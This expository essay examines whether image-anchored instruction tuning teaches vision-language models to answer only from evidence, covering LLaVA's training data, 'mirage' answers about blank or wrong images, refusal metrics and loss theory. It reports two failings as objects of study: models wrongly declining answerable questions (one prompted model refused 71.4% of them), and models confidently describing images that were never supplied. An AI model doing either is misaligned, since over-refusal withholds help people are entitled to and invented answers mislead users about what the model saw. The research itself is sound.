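# Do image-anchored instructions teach models to answer only from the evidence given?

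## What image-anchored instructions are and what restraint would look like

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts pictures as well as text. Developers train such models partly on examples that each contain an image, a request about that image and a target answer. An example is an image-anchored instruction if anyone could check the target answer by looking at the image. For example, a photograph of two dogs might be paired with the question "How many dogs are there?" and the answer "two".

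Image-anchored instructions supply the evidence with the question, whereas most text-only training questions depend on facts the model learned earlier. One might therefore hope that enough practice would teach evidential restraint, which means answering only what the supplied evidence supports and saying so when it does not support an answer. A more modest expectation is that the model will invent fewer details about real pictures but still answer when the picture is blank, missing or the wrong one.

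### How a vision-language model is built

Most such models have three parts, a design that *Vision Inference Former* (2026) calls prevalent. An image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises it. A connector converts those vectors into the kind that the language model uses for words. The language model takes the converted image vectors and the words of the request as a single sequence and writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

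LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, is one of the simplest versions of this design. Its encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions, and its language model is Vicuna, an open chat model. The encoder g turns an image X into features Z = g(X). The connector, a single matrix W, then turns these into vectors H = W·Z of the same length as the language model's word vectors. Later models follow the same plan with larger connectors. In Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image vectors enter the language model's context like those of any other token. The same steps turn a plain black rectangle into vectors too, so nothing in the design stops the model from answering a question about it.

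*Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026) classes some current models as "native" multimodal models, which learn visual and verbal representations together in one network, sometimes without a separate encoder. Findings about connector models may not apply to them.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they froze the encoder and the language model and adjusted only W, using 595,000 images with captions, until the language model could use the image vectors. The second stage was instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good replies. It turns a model that continues text into one that does what a user asks. They adjusted both W and the language model in this stage, in three passes over 158,000 examples. For each token of the target answer, training raises the probability that the model assigns to that token, given the image,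 the request and the answer so far. Only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

Instruction tuning raised the model's score from 21.5% to 85.1% in a test by Liu and colleagues, who had GPT-4 grade replies to 90 questions about 30 photographs. The percentages are relative to the replies of a text-only GPT-4 that was given accurate captions and object positions. Liu and colleagues generated the questions with the same procedure as the training data, so a high score shows that the model learned to answer answerable questions.

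### The LLaVA recipe

Later work often copied or extended this procedure. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) recounts that in early 2023 no strong model that could take images was publicly available to write training data. Liu and colleagues therefore used a text-only version of GPT-4. They started from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs that people had captioned and marked with bounding boxes, which are labelled rectangles that give each object's position. GPT-4 received the captions and box coordinates as text, not the photographs.

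One of their examples is a picture of people packing luggage into a black SUV in an underground garage. GPT-4 wrote three kinds of material from five captions and a list of coordinates for the people, suitcases, backpacks and cars. The conversation covers the type of vehicle and where it is parked. The detailed description places three people, two backpacks and a bicycle around the car. The reasoning question is what challenges these people face, and the answer is that they have to fit all their luggage into the car. The whole collection has about 58,000 conversation examples, 23,000 descriptions and 77,000 reasoning examples. The only human annotation the team added was a few hand-written samples for GPT-4 to imitate.

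Liu and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer as if it were seeing the picture, though it had only other people's descriptions. The targets are thus written as first-hand observations. Since the people who wrote the descriptions had looked at the photograph, a reader can check most of the statements against it, though *To See is to Believe* (2023) includes some that are wrong.

The limits on which questions GPT-4 could ask matter more for restraint. It was told to ask only questions with definite answers, either about things that are visible in the image and can be answered confidently, or about things that can confidently be determined to be absent. The instructions added, "Do not ask any question that cannot be answered confidently." They therefore allowed questions about absent objects but deliberately excluded questions that the image leaves open. Allowing a question did not guarantee that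 the data would include it, however. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, the follow-up that introduced LLaVA-1.5, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) report that the original model tends to say "yes" to yes/no questions, and attribute this to a lack of yes/no questions in its training data.

The hand-written samples are less strict than the instructions. In one, about a photo of a lone skier near a trail sign, the assistant is asked whether the skier is doing cross-country or downhill. It replies that the photo is not conclusive, but that the sign and the gentle terrain make cross-country more likely. GPT-4 was therefore given at least one example of a hedged answer, along with an instruction not to write questions that would call for one.

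By contrast, another sample describes a red fire hydrant deep in snow, and its last answer moves from the snow to delayed buses, struggling businesses and strain on power lines, which are plausible but not visible in the image. Nearly half of the 158,000 examples are reasoning examples, which concern what an image implies more than what it contains. The founding dataset is therefore only partly "image-anchored" in the strict sense, because some of its targets train the model to report what is in the picture, while others train it to elaborate in the same assured tone.

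### Five tests on one photograph

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs running on a beach. The larger dog is brown, there are no other animals in the frame, and neither collar has a legible tag. Five inputs based on this photograph distinguish behaviours that are often all called "hallucination".

| Test | What the model receives | Restrained reply | Failing reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible object | The photograph, and a question about the larger dog's colour | Brown | "White" is a hallucination; "I cannot tell" is a false abstention |
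| Absent object | The photograph, and a question about what the cat is doing | There is no cat in the picture | "Sleeping on the sand" is a hallucination |
| Unsettled question | The photograph, and a question about the dogs' names | The picture does not give their names | "Max and Bella" is a hallucination |
| Blank image | A black rectangle, and the question about the larger dog's colour | The image is blank | "Brown" is a mirage |
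| Wrong image | A picnic on another beach, and the question about the larger dog's colour | The picture shows a picnic and no dogs | "Brown" is a mirage |

A hallucination is content that a model states about a real input but that the input does not contain. A mirage, a term coined by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) in *Mirage*, is an answer given as if from an image when the image is absent, blank or the wrong one. They distinguish it from hallucination because the model makes up the frame of the conversation, describing a picture that nobody supplied, rather than filling in details within a valid frame. They worry about failed uploads, where the user believes the photograph went through and the reply gives no hint that it did not. The frontier models they tested described absent images more than 60% of the time on average.

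Asadi and colleagues defined the mirage for questions with no image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) widened the definition to cover wrong images. Its test pairs each question with four images in turn: its own, a black one, a genuine image from the same domain and an image from another domain. In the dogs example, the three substitutes might be the black rectangle, the picnic and a chest X-ray. Such substitutes are called counterfactual images because the question stays fixed and only the evidence changes. The mirage rate is the share of these invalid inputs that the model answers as though the evidence were there.

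The wrong-image test needs careful scoring. If the substitute beach had a dog on it, an answer about that dog would be proper. Ahmed and colleagues audited their 3,000 same-domain training pairs and found two where the substitute plausibly showed what the question asked about. People also find replies to same-domain wrong images hard to score. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 such replies, compared with 13 of 140 replies to blank images. Ahmed and colleagues' main judge, a model that reads a caption of the image actually shown, does not count a reply as a mirage if it ignores the question and accurately describes the picnic. The judge that Asadi and colleagues used reads only the reply and does count it, so the two judges' mirage rates are not directly comparable.

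In the absent-object test, the model should answer. The photograph supports the claim "There is no cat", so declining would be a false abstention, which means declining a question that the supplied evidence answers. The model should decline only in the last three tests, by withholding an answer and saying that the evidence is missing or insufficient. *Question Relevance in VQA* (2016) already made part of this distinction by separating questions with a false premise, like the one about the cat, from questions that fit the image. The question about the dogs' names poses a different difficulty, because the dogs are real and the question is sensible.

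How much hedging counts as declining to answer is a matter of convention. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) classes hedged answers as attempts. By that rule, the skier reply in LLaVA's samples is an attempt, even though it specified exactly what could not be determined from the photo. The rule is harsh on useful replies, but under a looser one, a model could guess freely and still be counted as declining if it added "perhaps".

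A correct answer on the visible-object test is weaker evidence that the model used the image than it seems. Many dogs are brown, so a model could get the colour right from prior knowledge, meaning what it expects from earlier training regardless of the present input. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for such cases by generating each reply twice, with and without the image. They labelled the with-image reply mirage-like if both replies gave the same answer in nearly the same words. Simple classifiers could distinguish these replies from the others using the model's internal activations while the image was present. They suggest that two processes are involved, guessing from the wording of the question and building a false internal picture, but they leave the causal test to future work. The label is only a proxy, since a model that would have guessed brown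 without the image might still have used the image when it was there. Still, it shows why accuracy on real images cannot replace tests with blank and wrong images.

### Why a refusal rate needs a second number

A model that answers every request by stating that the evidence is insufficient would correctly handle the questions about the dogs' names, the black rectangle and the picnic, and its mirage rate would be zero. But it would also fail answerable questions, such as what colour the dog is. A ranking based only on how often models decline unanswerable questions would put this useless model first.

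Real systems come closer to this than one might expect. Ahmed and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without extra training, to first judge whether the image supported the question. The mirage rate fell to 0.008, but the model wrongly declined 71.4% of the questions that came with their proper image. With a plainer instruction to abstain when appropriate, the mirage rate was 0.070 and the model wrongly declined 38.0% of those questions. The two measures need to be read together.

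The same caution applies to a result for LLaVA-1.5. VizWiz is a set of questions that visually impaired people asked about images, some of which cannot be answered from the image. When Liu and colleagues added an instruction to respond "Unanswerable" if the information was insufficient, the model correctly gave that response to 67.8% of the unanswerable questions, up from 11.1%. The model evidently had some ability to notice when information was missing. Because the figure covers only unanswerable questions, it doesn't measure how often the instruction also led the model to call answerable questions unanswerable.

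A model can also refuse for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Suresh and colleagues sort refusals into evidence-based ones, safety refusals, where the model treats the request as harmful, and generic ones, which give no clear reason. They gave three models 900 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying images, and varied only the instructions. One instruction was to refuse if the request "should not be answered", with no mention of images or evidence. Placed before the question, it raised refusals by InternVL3-2B, a small open model, from 13.9% to 55.3%. An instruction that did mention insufficient evidence raised them only to 40.9%. About a third of the refusals under the vaguer wording were generic. A rise this large can therefore come from a greater readiness to refuse, without the model getting better at noticing missing evidence.

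To catch blanket refusal, Suresh and colleagues also asked the models to explain what was in each image. This is a sensible minimum, but it is easy to pass because almost any picture allows some description. A model could describe the beach and still decline to say what colour the dog is. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a harder check called "dual accuracy", which credits a model only if it answers the ordinary version of a question and also withholds an answer from the unsolvable version. A model that always declines or always answers scores zero. LLaVA-1.5, prompted for best performance, got 68.8% of the ordinary questions right in the set where the unsolvable version has a mismatched image. With no hint that declining was allowed, its dual accuracy on that set was 0.0%.

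Ordinary accuracy scores, by contrast, penalise restraint. When Liu and colleagues gave the text-only GPT-4 a science exam without the pictures, it failed a substantial number of questions because it reported that it lacked an image or plot. That response would be right on the blank-image test, but the exam scored it as an error. One remedy the team tried was to use LLaVA's answer whenever GPT-4 gave none.

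### Two hypotheses

On the first hypothesis, image-anchored instructions teach a general rule of consulting the evidence. The dogs, the SUV and the skier have little in common except that the right answer depends on the picture, and a model that checks the picture each time will do better over 158,000 examples than one that corrects its mistakes one at a time. If the model learns to find support in the input before answering, it should say that it cannot tell when it finds none. It can already express this, because the underlying language model was trained on many texts in which people say that they cannot tell. LLaVA-1.5 provides some support for the hypothesis. Shown a beach with a city skyline, told to point out factual errors in the question and asked what was happening in the desert, it replied that there were no deserts in the image. The original LLaVA, given the same prompt, said that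 the scene was set in a desert.

On the second hypothesis, the training corrects particular errors about real images, so the model invents fewer objects, counts better and names colours more accurately. Every LLaVA-type example pairs a question with its own picture and nearly always with an answer, so the model rarely if ever sees a case where it should not have answered. Ahmed and colleagues make this point about ordinary training data in general, which contain no absent or mismatched images. The model may not even need to use the image. Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning*, show a text-only model that answers a visual question correctly from language patterns alone, and warn that training on responses does not prevent this shortcut. *Multimodal Foundation Models* advises creating training data for whatever task one wants a model to perform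 in use, which also fits the second hypothesis.

The cleanest way to tell the two hypotheses apart is to train a model on real images with correct answers, including answers that say an object is absent, but without blank images, wrong images or examples of declining to answer, and then compare it with the same model before that training. If the general rule is right, mirage rates should fall on blank and wrong images. The model should also admit more often that it does not know the dogs' names, while still rarely abstaining on questions it can answer, and it should show the same habit when the evidence is a written passage. The narrower hypothesis predicts better scores on visible and absent objects, but the same or worse results on the other three tests.

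Intermediate results are possible and informative. Suppose the developers add blank images paired with training answers that decline to respond. If the model then also stops answering about the picnic, it has generalised some way beyond its examples rather than learning only to recognise black rectangles. A model that declines more on everything, including the brown dog, supports neither hypothesis. Improvement on written passages would need a further control, because developers often mix in text-only material that could produce the improvement without the pictures (40,000 of the 665,000 examples behind LLaVA-1.5 were text conversations).

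## Theory: what the training loss rewards and what it never touches

The narrower hypothesis has a mathematical counterpart. Ahmed and colleagues argue that mirages follow from the standard training objective rather than from defects in particular models. During training, a model can often ignore the picture with little increase in loss, and the training data never include the blank and mismatched inputs on which mirages occur.

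### The price of ignoring the picture

Let V be the image, Q the question and A the target answer. A model with weights θ gives the answer a probability p_θ(A | Q, V). The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the training distribution:

L(θ) = E[−log p_θ(A | Q, V)]

The loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A target adds 0.15 bits to the loss if the model gave it a 90% chance and 3.32 bits if the model gave it a 10% chance, so confident mistakes increase the loss sharply.

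Even a perfect model cannot always reach zero, because some pictures leave the answer open. Its loss is the conditional entropy H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the question and has seen the picture. Someone who knows only the question faces the uncertainty H(A | Q), which is never smaller. The difference is the conditional mutual information between answer and image:

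I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

This quantity measures how much information the picture adds about the answer when the question is already known. By Proposition 1 of Ahmed and colleagues, it also equals the loss of the best model that ignores the picture minus the loss of the best model that reads it. For any fixed input, the expected loss is smallest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the answers. A model that reads the picture can match the frequencies for each pairing of question and picture, so its lowest possible loss is H(A | Q, V). A model that ignores the picture can match only the frequencies for each question across all the pictures paired with it, so its lowest possible loss is H(A | Q).

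Suppose a model is asked whether the dog in a picture is wearing a collar. The picture always settles the question, and the answer is "yes" for 90% of the training pictures. A model that reads the picture has a loss of zero. A model that ignores it does best by giving "yes" a 90% probability every time, for an average loss of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits per question. That loss would be 1 bit if the answers were evenly split and 0.081 bits if 99% were "yes". Developers can therefore change the incentive to look at the picture just by changing the mix of answers.

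Ahmed and colleagues call a model a "mirage solution" if its answers do not vary with the picture and its loss is within some tolerance of the minimum. When the picture adds less information than the tolerance, the best model that ignores the picture qualifies, so they conclude that the loss cannot show whether a model uses its images. This conclusion depends heavily on the tolerance, because if the picture adds any information, the best model that uses it has a lower loss, and perfect training would produce that model. They acknowledge in an appendix that their proposition does not show that training ends at a mirage solution. They hypothesize that it might because the language model is already good at predicting answers from text, which leaves little error to drive improvement in the visual pathway.

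Question sets vary widely in how much the image matters. Ahmed and colleagues tested five models on 4,751 questions from ten domains, with and without the images. Seeing the image raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on a set of expert medical questions and by 77.3 points on questions about scanned documents. They caution that these gains are not estimates of I(A; V | Q). Still, the results suggest that a model could ignore the image with little increase in training loss on the medical questions, but probably not on the document questions.

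LLaVA's training data probably include both answers that depend heavily on the image and answers that barely depend on it. A model can't predict a detailed description from the request alone, so training on those examples strongly rewards using the image. Some of the reasoning answers may depend on the image much less.

### Inputs outside the loss

A model that makes careful use of every real photograph may still produce mirages. Every training example has a picture that fits its question, so the loss does not depend on how the model answers when the image is missing or mismatched. Suppose two models behave identically on every training example, but when given a black rectangle and the question about the larger dog's colour, one outputs that the image is blank and the other outputs "brown". Their losses are equal, and adding any number of examples of the same kind would not separate them.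 This is Proposition 2, and it holds however informative the training pictures are.

The proposition leaves open what the model will do with the black rectangle. To get a prediction, Ahmed and colleagues add an assumption: the model imputes the missing picture, meaning that it fills the gap with what it would expect to see. In symbols, with ∅ for the missing image,

p_θ(a | q, ∅) = ∫ p_θ(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv ≈ p_θ(a | q, v*)

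Here p̂(v | q) is the probability of each picture v given the question, as the model learned it in training, and v* is the most probable picture. The integral averages the answers the model would give to all the pictures it might have received. Suppose 60% of the pictures that come with the colour question show a brown dog, 25% a black one and 15% a white one. The average then gives "brown" a probability of 60%. The approximation on the right replaces all of these pictures with v*, which would push "brown" close to 100%. The approximation is reasonable only if one kind of picture is far more probable than the others. A model that always outputs its most probable answer will reply "brown" with or without the approximation.

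The formula also connects the two propositions. If p̂ matches the true frequencies and the model reads real pictures perfectly, the integral equals p(a | q), the answer distribution of the best model that ignores pictures. So, given a blank image, a perfect reader that imputes would have the same answer distribution as that picture-ignoring model has for any image.

Asadi and colleagues reported that mirages skew towards alarming medical findings. Imputation would explain this skew, because people tend to collect and ask about images that show something noteworthy, so the imputed image would be noteworthy too. But a model that had only learned which answers usually follow which questions would show the same skew without imputing an image.

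The default could also be a constant prediction. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move further from the training data, a network's predictions often converge on a constant, close to the best prediction it could make without seeing any input. If almost all training targets are answers rather than statements declining to answer, that constant will also be an answer. On both accounts the model answers the question about the black rectangle, but this prediction depends on the added assumption about how networks behave on inputs that training didn't cover, and does not follow from Proposition 2.

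### Contrasting right and wrong pictures

One remedy that Ahmed and colleagues propose is a second loss that makes ignoring the picture more expensive. It takes a question, its correct answer and K images, of which only one, v₀, belongs to the question. For each image it computes an "evidence advantage", which is how much more probable the answer is with that image than with none:

𝒜(v, q, a) = log p_θ(a | q, v) − log p_θ(a | q, ∅)

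The contrast loss is low when the right image has a larger advantage than the wrong ones:

L_C(θ) = −E[log( exp 𝒜(v₀, q, a) / Σₖ exp 𝒜(vₖ, q, a) )]

The blank-image term is the same for all K images, so it cancels. The logarithm then contains the probability of the answer given the right image, divided by the sum of its probabilities given each of the K images. Suppose a model gives "brown" a probability of 0.9 with the right photograph and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 with three wrong ones. The fraction is 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 and the loss is 0.74 bits. A model that ignores the picture gives "brown" the same probability with all four photographs, so its fraction is one quarter and its loss is log 4, or 2 bits.

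Theorem 1 generalises this example. Any model that ignores the picture has a contrast loss of exactly log K. If the picture carries any information about the answer, no such model minimises the combined loss L + λL_C for any positive weight λ.

This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because by Proposition 1 the ordinary loss alone already rules out picture-ignoring models at its exact minimum, under the same condition. The contrast only increases the penalty for ignoring the picture. Another part of the theorem limits that increase by showing that log K − L_C(θ) can never exceed I(A; V | Q), so the penalty rises from I(A; V | Q) to at most (1 + λ) times that amount. In the collar example with λ = 1, it rises from 0.469 bits to at most 0.938. When pictures add almost no information about the answer, the contrast barely increases the penalty unless λ is very large.

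The theorem concerns the population optimum, the best possible model given unlimited data and enough flexibility to represent any pattern of answers. It does not bound the mirage rate of a model trained in practice. It also does not cover the contrast in Ahmed and colleagues' main experiments, which compares vector representations of questions and images without using the answers. In a side experiment on one model, they did train with the theorem's contrast, and the mirage rate was 0.718, compared with 0.759 for the original model.

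The cancellation makes that small effect unsurprising. The contrast does not constrain what the model does with a blank image. With a wrong image, it makes "brown" relatively less probable, but it does not favour declining over another answer such as "white". Ahmed and colleagues therefore add a second stage that includes blank and wrong images in the training data with declines as their targets, so that the ordinary cross-entropy loss covers those inputs. A model that minimised this loss exactly would always decline on them and answer as before on proper images, though real training may stop well short of that.

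### When guessing is the best policy

Scoring can also discourage models from declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider tests that give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A wrong guess scores the same as declining, and some possible answer always has a chance of being right, so declining is never the best response. If "Max and Bella" has one chance in ten thousand of being the dogs' names, guessing it earns 0.0001 points on average, while declining earns zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed use this kind of scoring.

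A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model whose best answer has probability p of being right expects

p − L(1 − p)

points from answering. This is greater than zero only if p > L/(1 + L). Calling that threshold t and solving for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t). A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering only above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 only above 75% and a penalty of 9 only above 90%.

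However, a model that answers only above a confidence threshold can still answer without evidence. Suppose the collar question is paired with a black rectangle and the penalty for a wrong answer is 3. If the answer key still comes from the original photograph, "yes" has a 90% chance of being marked correct, well above the 75% threshold, so the best policy is to produce a mirage. Declining becomes optimal only if the grader marks every substantive answer about a blank image as wrong. Ahmed and colleagues make the same distinction when they contrast their method with earlier work on abstention. They hold that a model should decline when the input doesn't support the question, however likely a guess is to be correct.

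Models do not follow stated thresholds closely. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models 4,326 short factual questions together with the scoring rule. The models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that the open model Gemma 27B, given no threshold in its instructions, tended to abstain when its confidence fell below about 39%. That threshold is optimal for a penalty of about 0.63, so the model does not behave entirely as if wrong guesses carried no penalty.

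The scoring argument applies to image-anchored instructions only indirectly, because instruction tuning does not award points. A model that minimises cross-entropy will decline about as often as its training targets do for similar inputs, which for LLaVA means hardly ever. Scoring matters later, when developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own outputs, or choose between versions of a model by benchmark accuracy. At both stages, ordinary scoring favours answering over declining, as the training data does.

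Kalai and colleagues also analyse the cross-entropy loss of the first training stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They prove that a model whose probabilities fit its training text will make errors about arbitrary facts, even if the text is error-free and includes many admissions of ignorance. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Image-anchored questions mostly avoid this problem because the dog's colour is in the input, so the model does not have to remember it. The dogs' names, like the birthdays, follow no pattern that the model could use to work them out.

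### Where restraint could still come from

The hypothesis that models learn a general rule of consulting the evidence could still be true. Proposition 2 shows that the loss is the same for a model that declines to answer on a blank image and one that invents an answer, so which one training produces depends on the starting weights, the architecture and the optimiser. For example, instruction tuning could preserve or weaken any tendency the language model already had to admit ignorance.

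Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that when a training question is beyond what a model knows, the model cannot learn the answer in a way that generalizes, but it can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. They call this a "blind guess" and find that models default to it on new unfamiliar questions. In their trivia tests with Llama 2 7B, a text-only model, a version trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A version trained to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. A third version had the same number of "I don't know" targets, spread at random over familiar and unfamiliar questions, and its rate of declining to answer did not vary with familiarity.

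They found the same pattern with reinforcement learning. With a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong answer or an abstention, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. It abstained on them when the reward for abstaining was raised to 0. This matches the threshold calculation, since under the second scheme answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if p is above 60%.

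A question about a detail too small or blurred for the image encoder to capture might be the visual counterpart of an unfamiliar question. If the target answers to such questions are confident, the model learns to guess from the wording, and it may guess the same way when the image is blank. If they admit uncertainty, as the skier reply does, the model could learn to admit it for blank images too. This extends Kang and colleagues' finding from missing knowledge to missing visual evidence, which they did not test. It also implies that which training questions are paired with declines matters more than how many are.

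Models rewarded for refusing unanswerable questions in one subject can also learn to refuse them in another. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained language models on maths problems with one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal. Refusals of unanswerable questions fell by more than 80% in some cases. They then replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions for which only "I don't know" earned the point. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way refused 94% of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 1% after the standard training, although every training problem was mathematical. All five of their tests with answerable questions were also mathematical, so the result does not show how often the model refused factual questions that it could have answered. A smaller maths model hardly changed, refusing 4% of the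 unanswerable problems in one test, up from zero. Even where refusal transferred to factual questions, the model had learned it from problems that rewarded refusal, and standard image-anchored data have no equivalent.

Such data can include questions about objects that are not in the picture, like whether there is a cat in the beach photograph. A model that learned to answer this by checking the picture for a cat could make the same check when asked whether a black rectangle contains a dog, and reply that it doesn't. But the model could instead have learned that cats seldom appear on beaches, which wouldn't help it with the rectangle.

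## Training on questions about absent objects

The choice of absent objects in training questions partly determines whether a model learns to check a beach photograph for a cat or learns only that cats are rare on beaches.

Object hallucination means naming objects that the picture does not contain. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, looked for its causes in the instruction data. Most early instruction sets drew on COCO, the photograph collection behind LLaVA, where a few kinds of object account for much of what is shown. In captions by four models, on average 42% to 55% of the hallucinated objects in a picture were among the ten most common of COCO's 80 categories. The models also tended to name absent objects that often appear alongside something in the picture. In pictures with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the hallucinated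 objects were among the ten that most often accompany dining tables. These are correlations, and the language model could have learned such associations, like that of chairs with tables, from ordinary text in its earlier training.

The mix of answers in the training data also matters. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) write in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* that developers had trained most models only on positive instructions, whose premises are true of the picture. A survey, *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), also attributes some models' consistent "yes" answers to such data. LLaVA's developers had instead attributed them to a lack of yes/no questions of any kind. If the imbalance is the cause, adding yes/no questions will help only if many of the answers are "no".

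The obvious remedy is to add negative instructions, which are training questions about something a real image does not contain, with a target answer that denies or corrects it. These should also make a model that ignores the picture wrong more often, because they bring the answers closer to an even split, as in the collar example. That holds only if the model can't guess the answer from the wording, as it might if every absent object were bizarre.

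### POPE and the model that always says yes

Li and colleagues built a test of this bias called POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) still uses. POPE consists of questions like "Is there a chair in the image?", half of them about objects that are present. The original version has 500 COCO images with six questions each.

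Three sampling methods supply the absent objects. Random sampling takes any object missing from the picture, popular sampling takes the missing objects that are most common in the whole dataset, and adversarial sampling takes the missing objects that most often appear with the ones in the picture. For a picture of two dogs on a beach, these might be a toaster, a chair and a frisbee, respectively.

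A model that always answers "yes" gets the 1,500 questions about present objects right and the 1,500 about absent objects wrong, so its accuracy is 50%. Its recall, the share of present objects that it confirms, is 100%. Its precision, the share of its "yes" answers that are correct, is 50%. Li and colleagues' main score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 66.7%

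A model that always answered "no" would have the same accuracy, but its recall would be zero, and its F1 would be zero by convention. F1, the main score, therefore penalises a bias towards "no" much more than a bias towards "yes". MultiModal-GPT, an early open model, answered "yes" to every popular and adversarial question, and LLaVA did so for 99.1% of the adversarial ones. InstructBLIP, the best model tested, was right 88.7% of the time with random sampling, 81.4% with popular and 74.4% with adversarial. Its recall hardly changed, so nearly all of the drop came from answering "yes" about plausible objects that were not there.

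A different mix of questions can inflate the score of a model biased toward "no". *Detecting Object Hallucinations* adds a set of questions on another photograph collection, covering one present and three absent objects per picture. A model that always answered "no" would be 75% accurate on this set.

Every POPE question can be answered from the picture. The test can detect a model that says yes to everything, but it has no unanswerable questions like the one about the dogs' names.

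### LRV-Instruction

Liu, Lin and colleagues created LRV-Instruction, a set of more than 400,000 instructions with both positive and negative examples. Like LLaVA's developers, they had a text-only GPT-4 write the examples from image descriptions. The descriptions came from Visual Genome, which typically has captions for 21 regions of each image. For one kind of negative example, they asked GPT-4 to write misleading instructions that mentioned objects, activities or attributes missing from the image, and to explain why each was misleading. They used the explanation as the target answer. For another kind, they asked for instructions that gave wrong attributes to objects that were in the image, such as the wrong colour for a woman's trousers.

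The third kind altered facts in the captions of charts and news photographs. A caption about COVID-19 cases in Japan became one about influenza in France, and the target answer was "No" followed by the original caption. Ten annotators checked 500 examples from the whole set and found 85% of the answers acceptable. The dataset was meant to teach accuracy, but a fair number of its target answers were wrong.

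The team then trained two models on the data. They replaced the LLaVA examples in mPLUG-Owl's training with LRV-Instruction. On MME, a general benchmark of yes/no questions, the model's accuracy rose from 55% to 78% on questions where the correct answer was "no" and from 62% to 69% where it was "yes". MiniGPT-4 improved from 54% to 68% on the "no" questions and from 53% to 58% on the "yes" questions. A model that had only become more likely to say "no" would have lost accuracy on the "yes" questions. But Liu, Lin and colleagues credit the gains on those questions to the wider range of tasks in the new data, and the comparison can't separate the effect of that wider range from the effect of the negative instructions.

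On POPE, the tuned mPLUG-Owl was 86% accurate with random sampling, 73% with popular and 65% with adversarial. The original model had scored 53%, 51% and 51% in Li and colleagues' tests, and 52%, 57% and 60% in Liu, Lin and colleagues' own. Tuning therefore added about 33 points for random objects but 5 to 14, depending on the baseline, for the plausible objects used in adversarial sampling, as one would expect if the model had partly learned which objects are unlikely.

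The most informative experiment varied the ratio of positive to negative training examples. With two positives for every negative, the model answered 95% of positive questions correctly. This fell to 92% with an even split, 87% with two negatives for every positive and 10% with negatives only. Accuracy on negative questions rose from under 10% with positives only to over 90% with negatives only. The model trained only on negatives scored best on absent objects but was close to useless, because it denied nearly everything. Liu, Lin and colleagues conclude that an even split performs best on both sets, but in their results it is a compromise, since other ratios scored higher on each set.

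All of these tests paired true or false claims with a real, matching image. A later retest covered whether the same data help with blank and wrong images.

### Preference training

Most of the newer work uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers. For a picture v and question q, the data contain an accepted answer a⁺ and a rejected answer a⁻. Training widens the gap between their probabilities, compared with the gap in a frozen copy of the original model:

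L_DPO(θ) = −E[log σ(β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref))], where Δ_θ = log p_θ(a⁺ | q, v) − log p_θ(a⁻ | q, v)

Δ_ref is the same difference for the frozen copy. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. β sets how strongly the loss responds to a change in the gap, and is 0.1 in both studies below.

Suppose the question is "What is the cat on the beach doing?" The accepted answer is "There is no cat", the rejected one is "Sleeping on the sand", and the original model makes the rejected answer ten times as probable as the accepted one. At the start of training the two gaps are equal, so σ is one half and the loss is 1 bit. Once the answers are equally probable, Δ_θ has grown by 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10) and the loss is 0.84 bits. When the accepted answer is ten times as probable as the rejected one, the loss is 0.71 bits.

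Unlike ordinary instruction tuning, DPO shows the model the specific mistake to avoid. But the model can still lower the DPO loss without using the picture. If every accepted answer in the data denied something, it could do so just by making denials more probable. Like the cross-entropy loss, the DPO loss also doesn't constrain how the model responds to inputs that are missing from the data, such as black rectangles.

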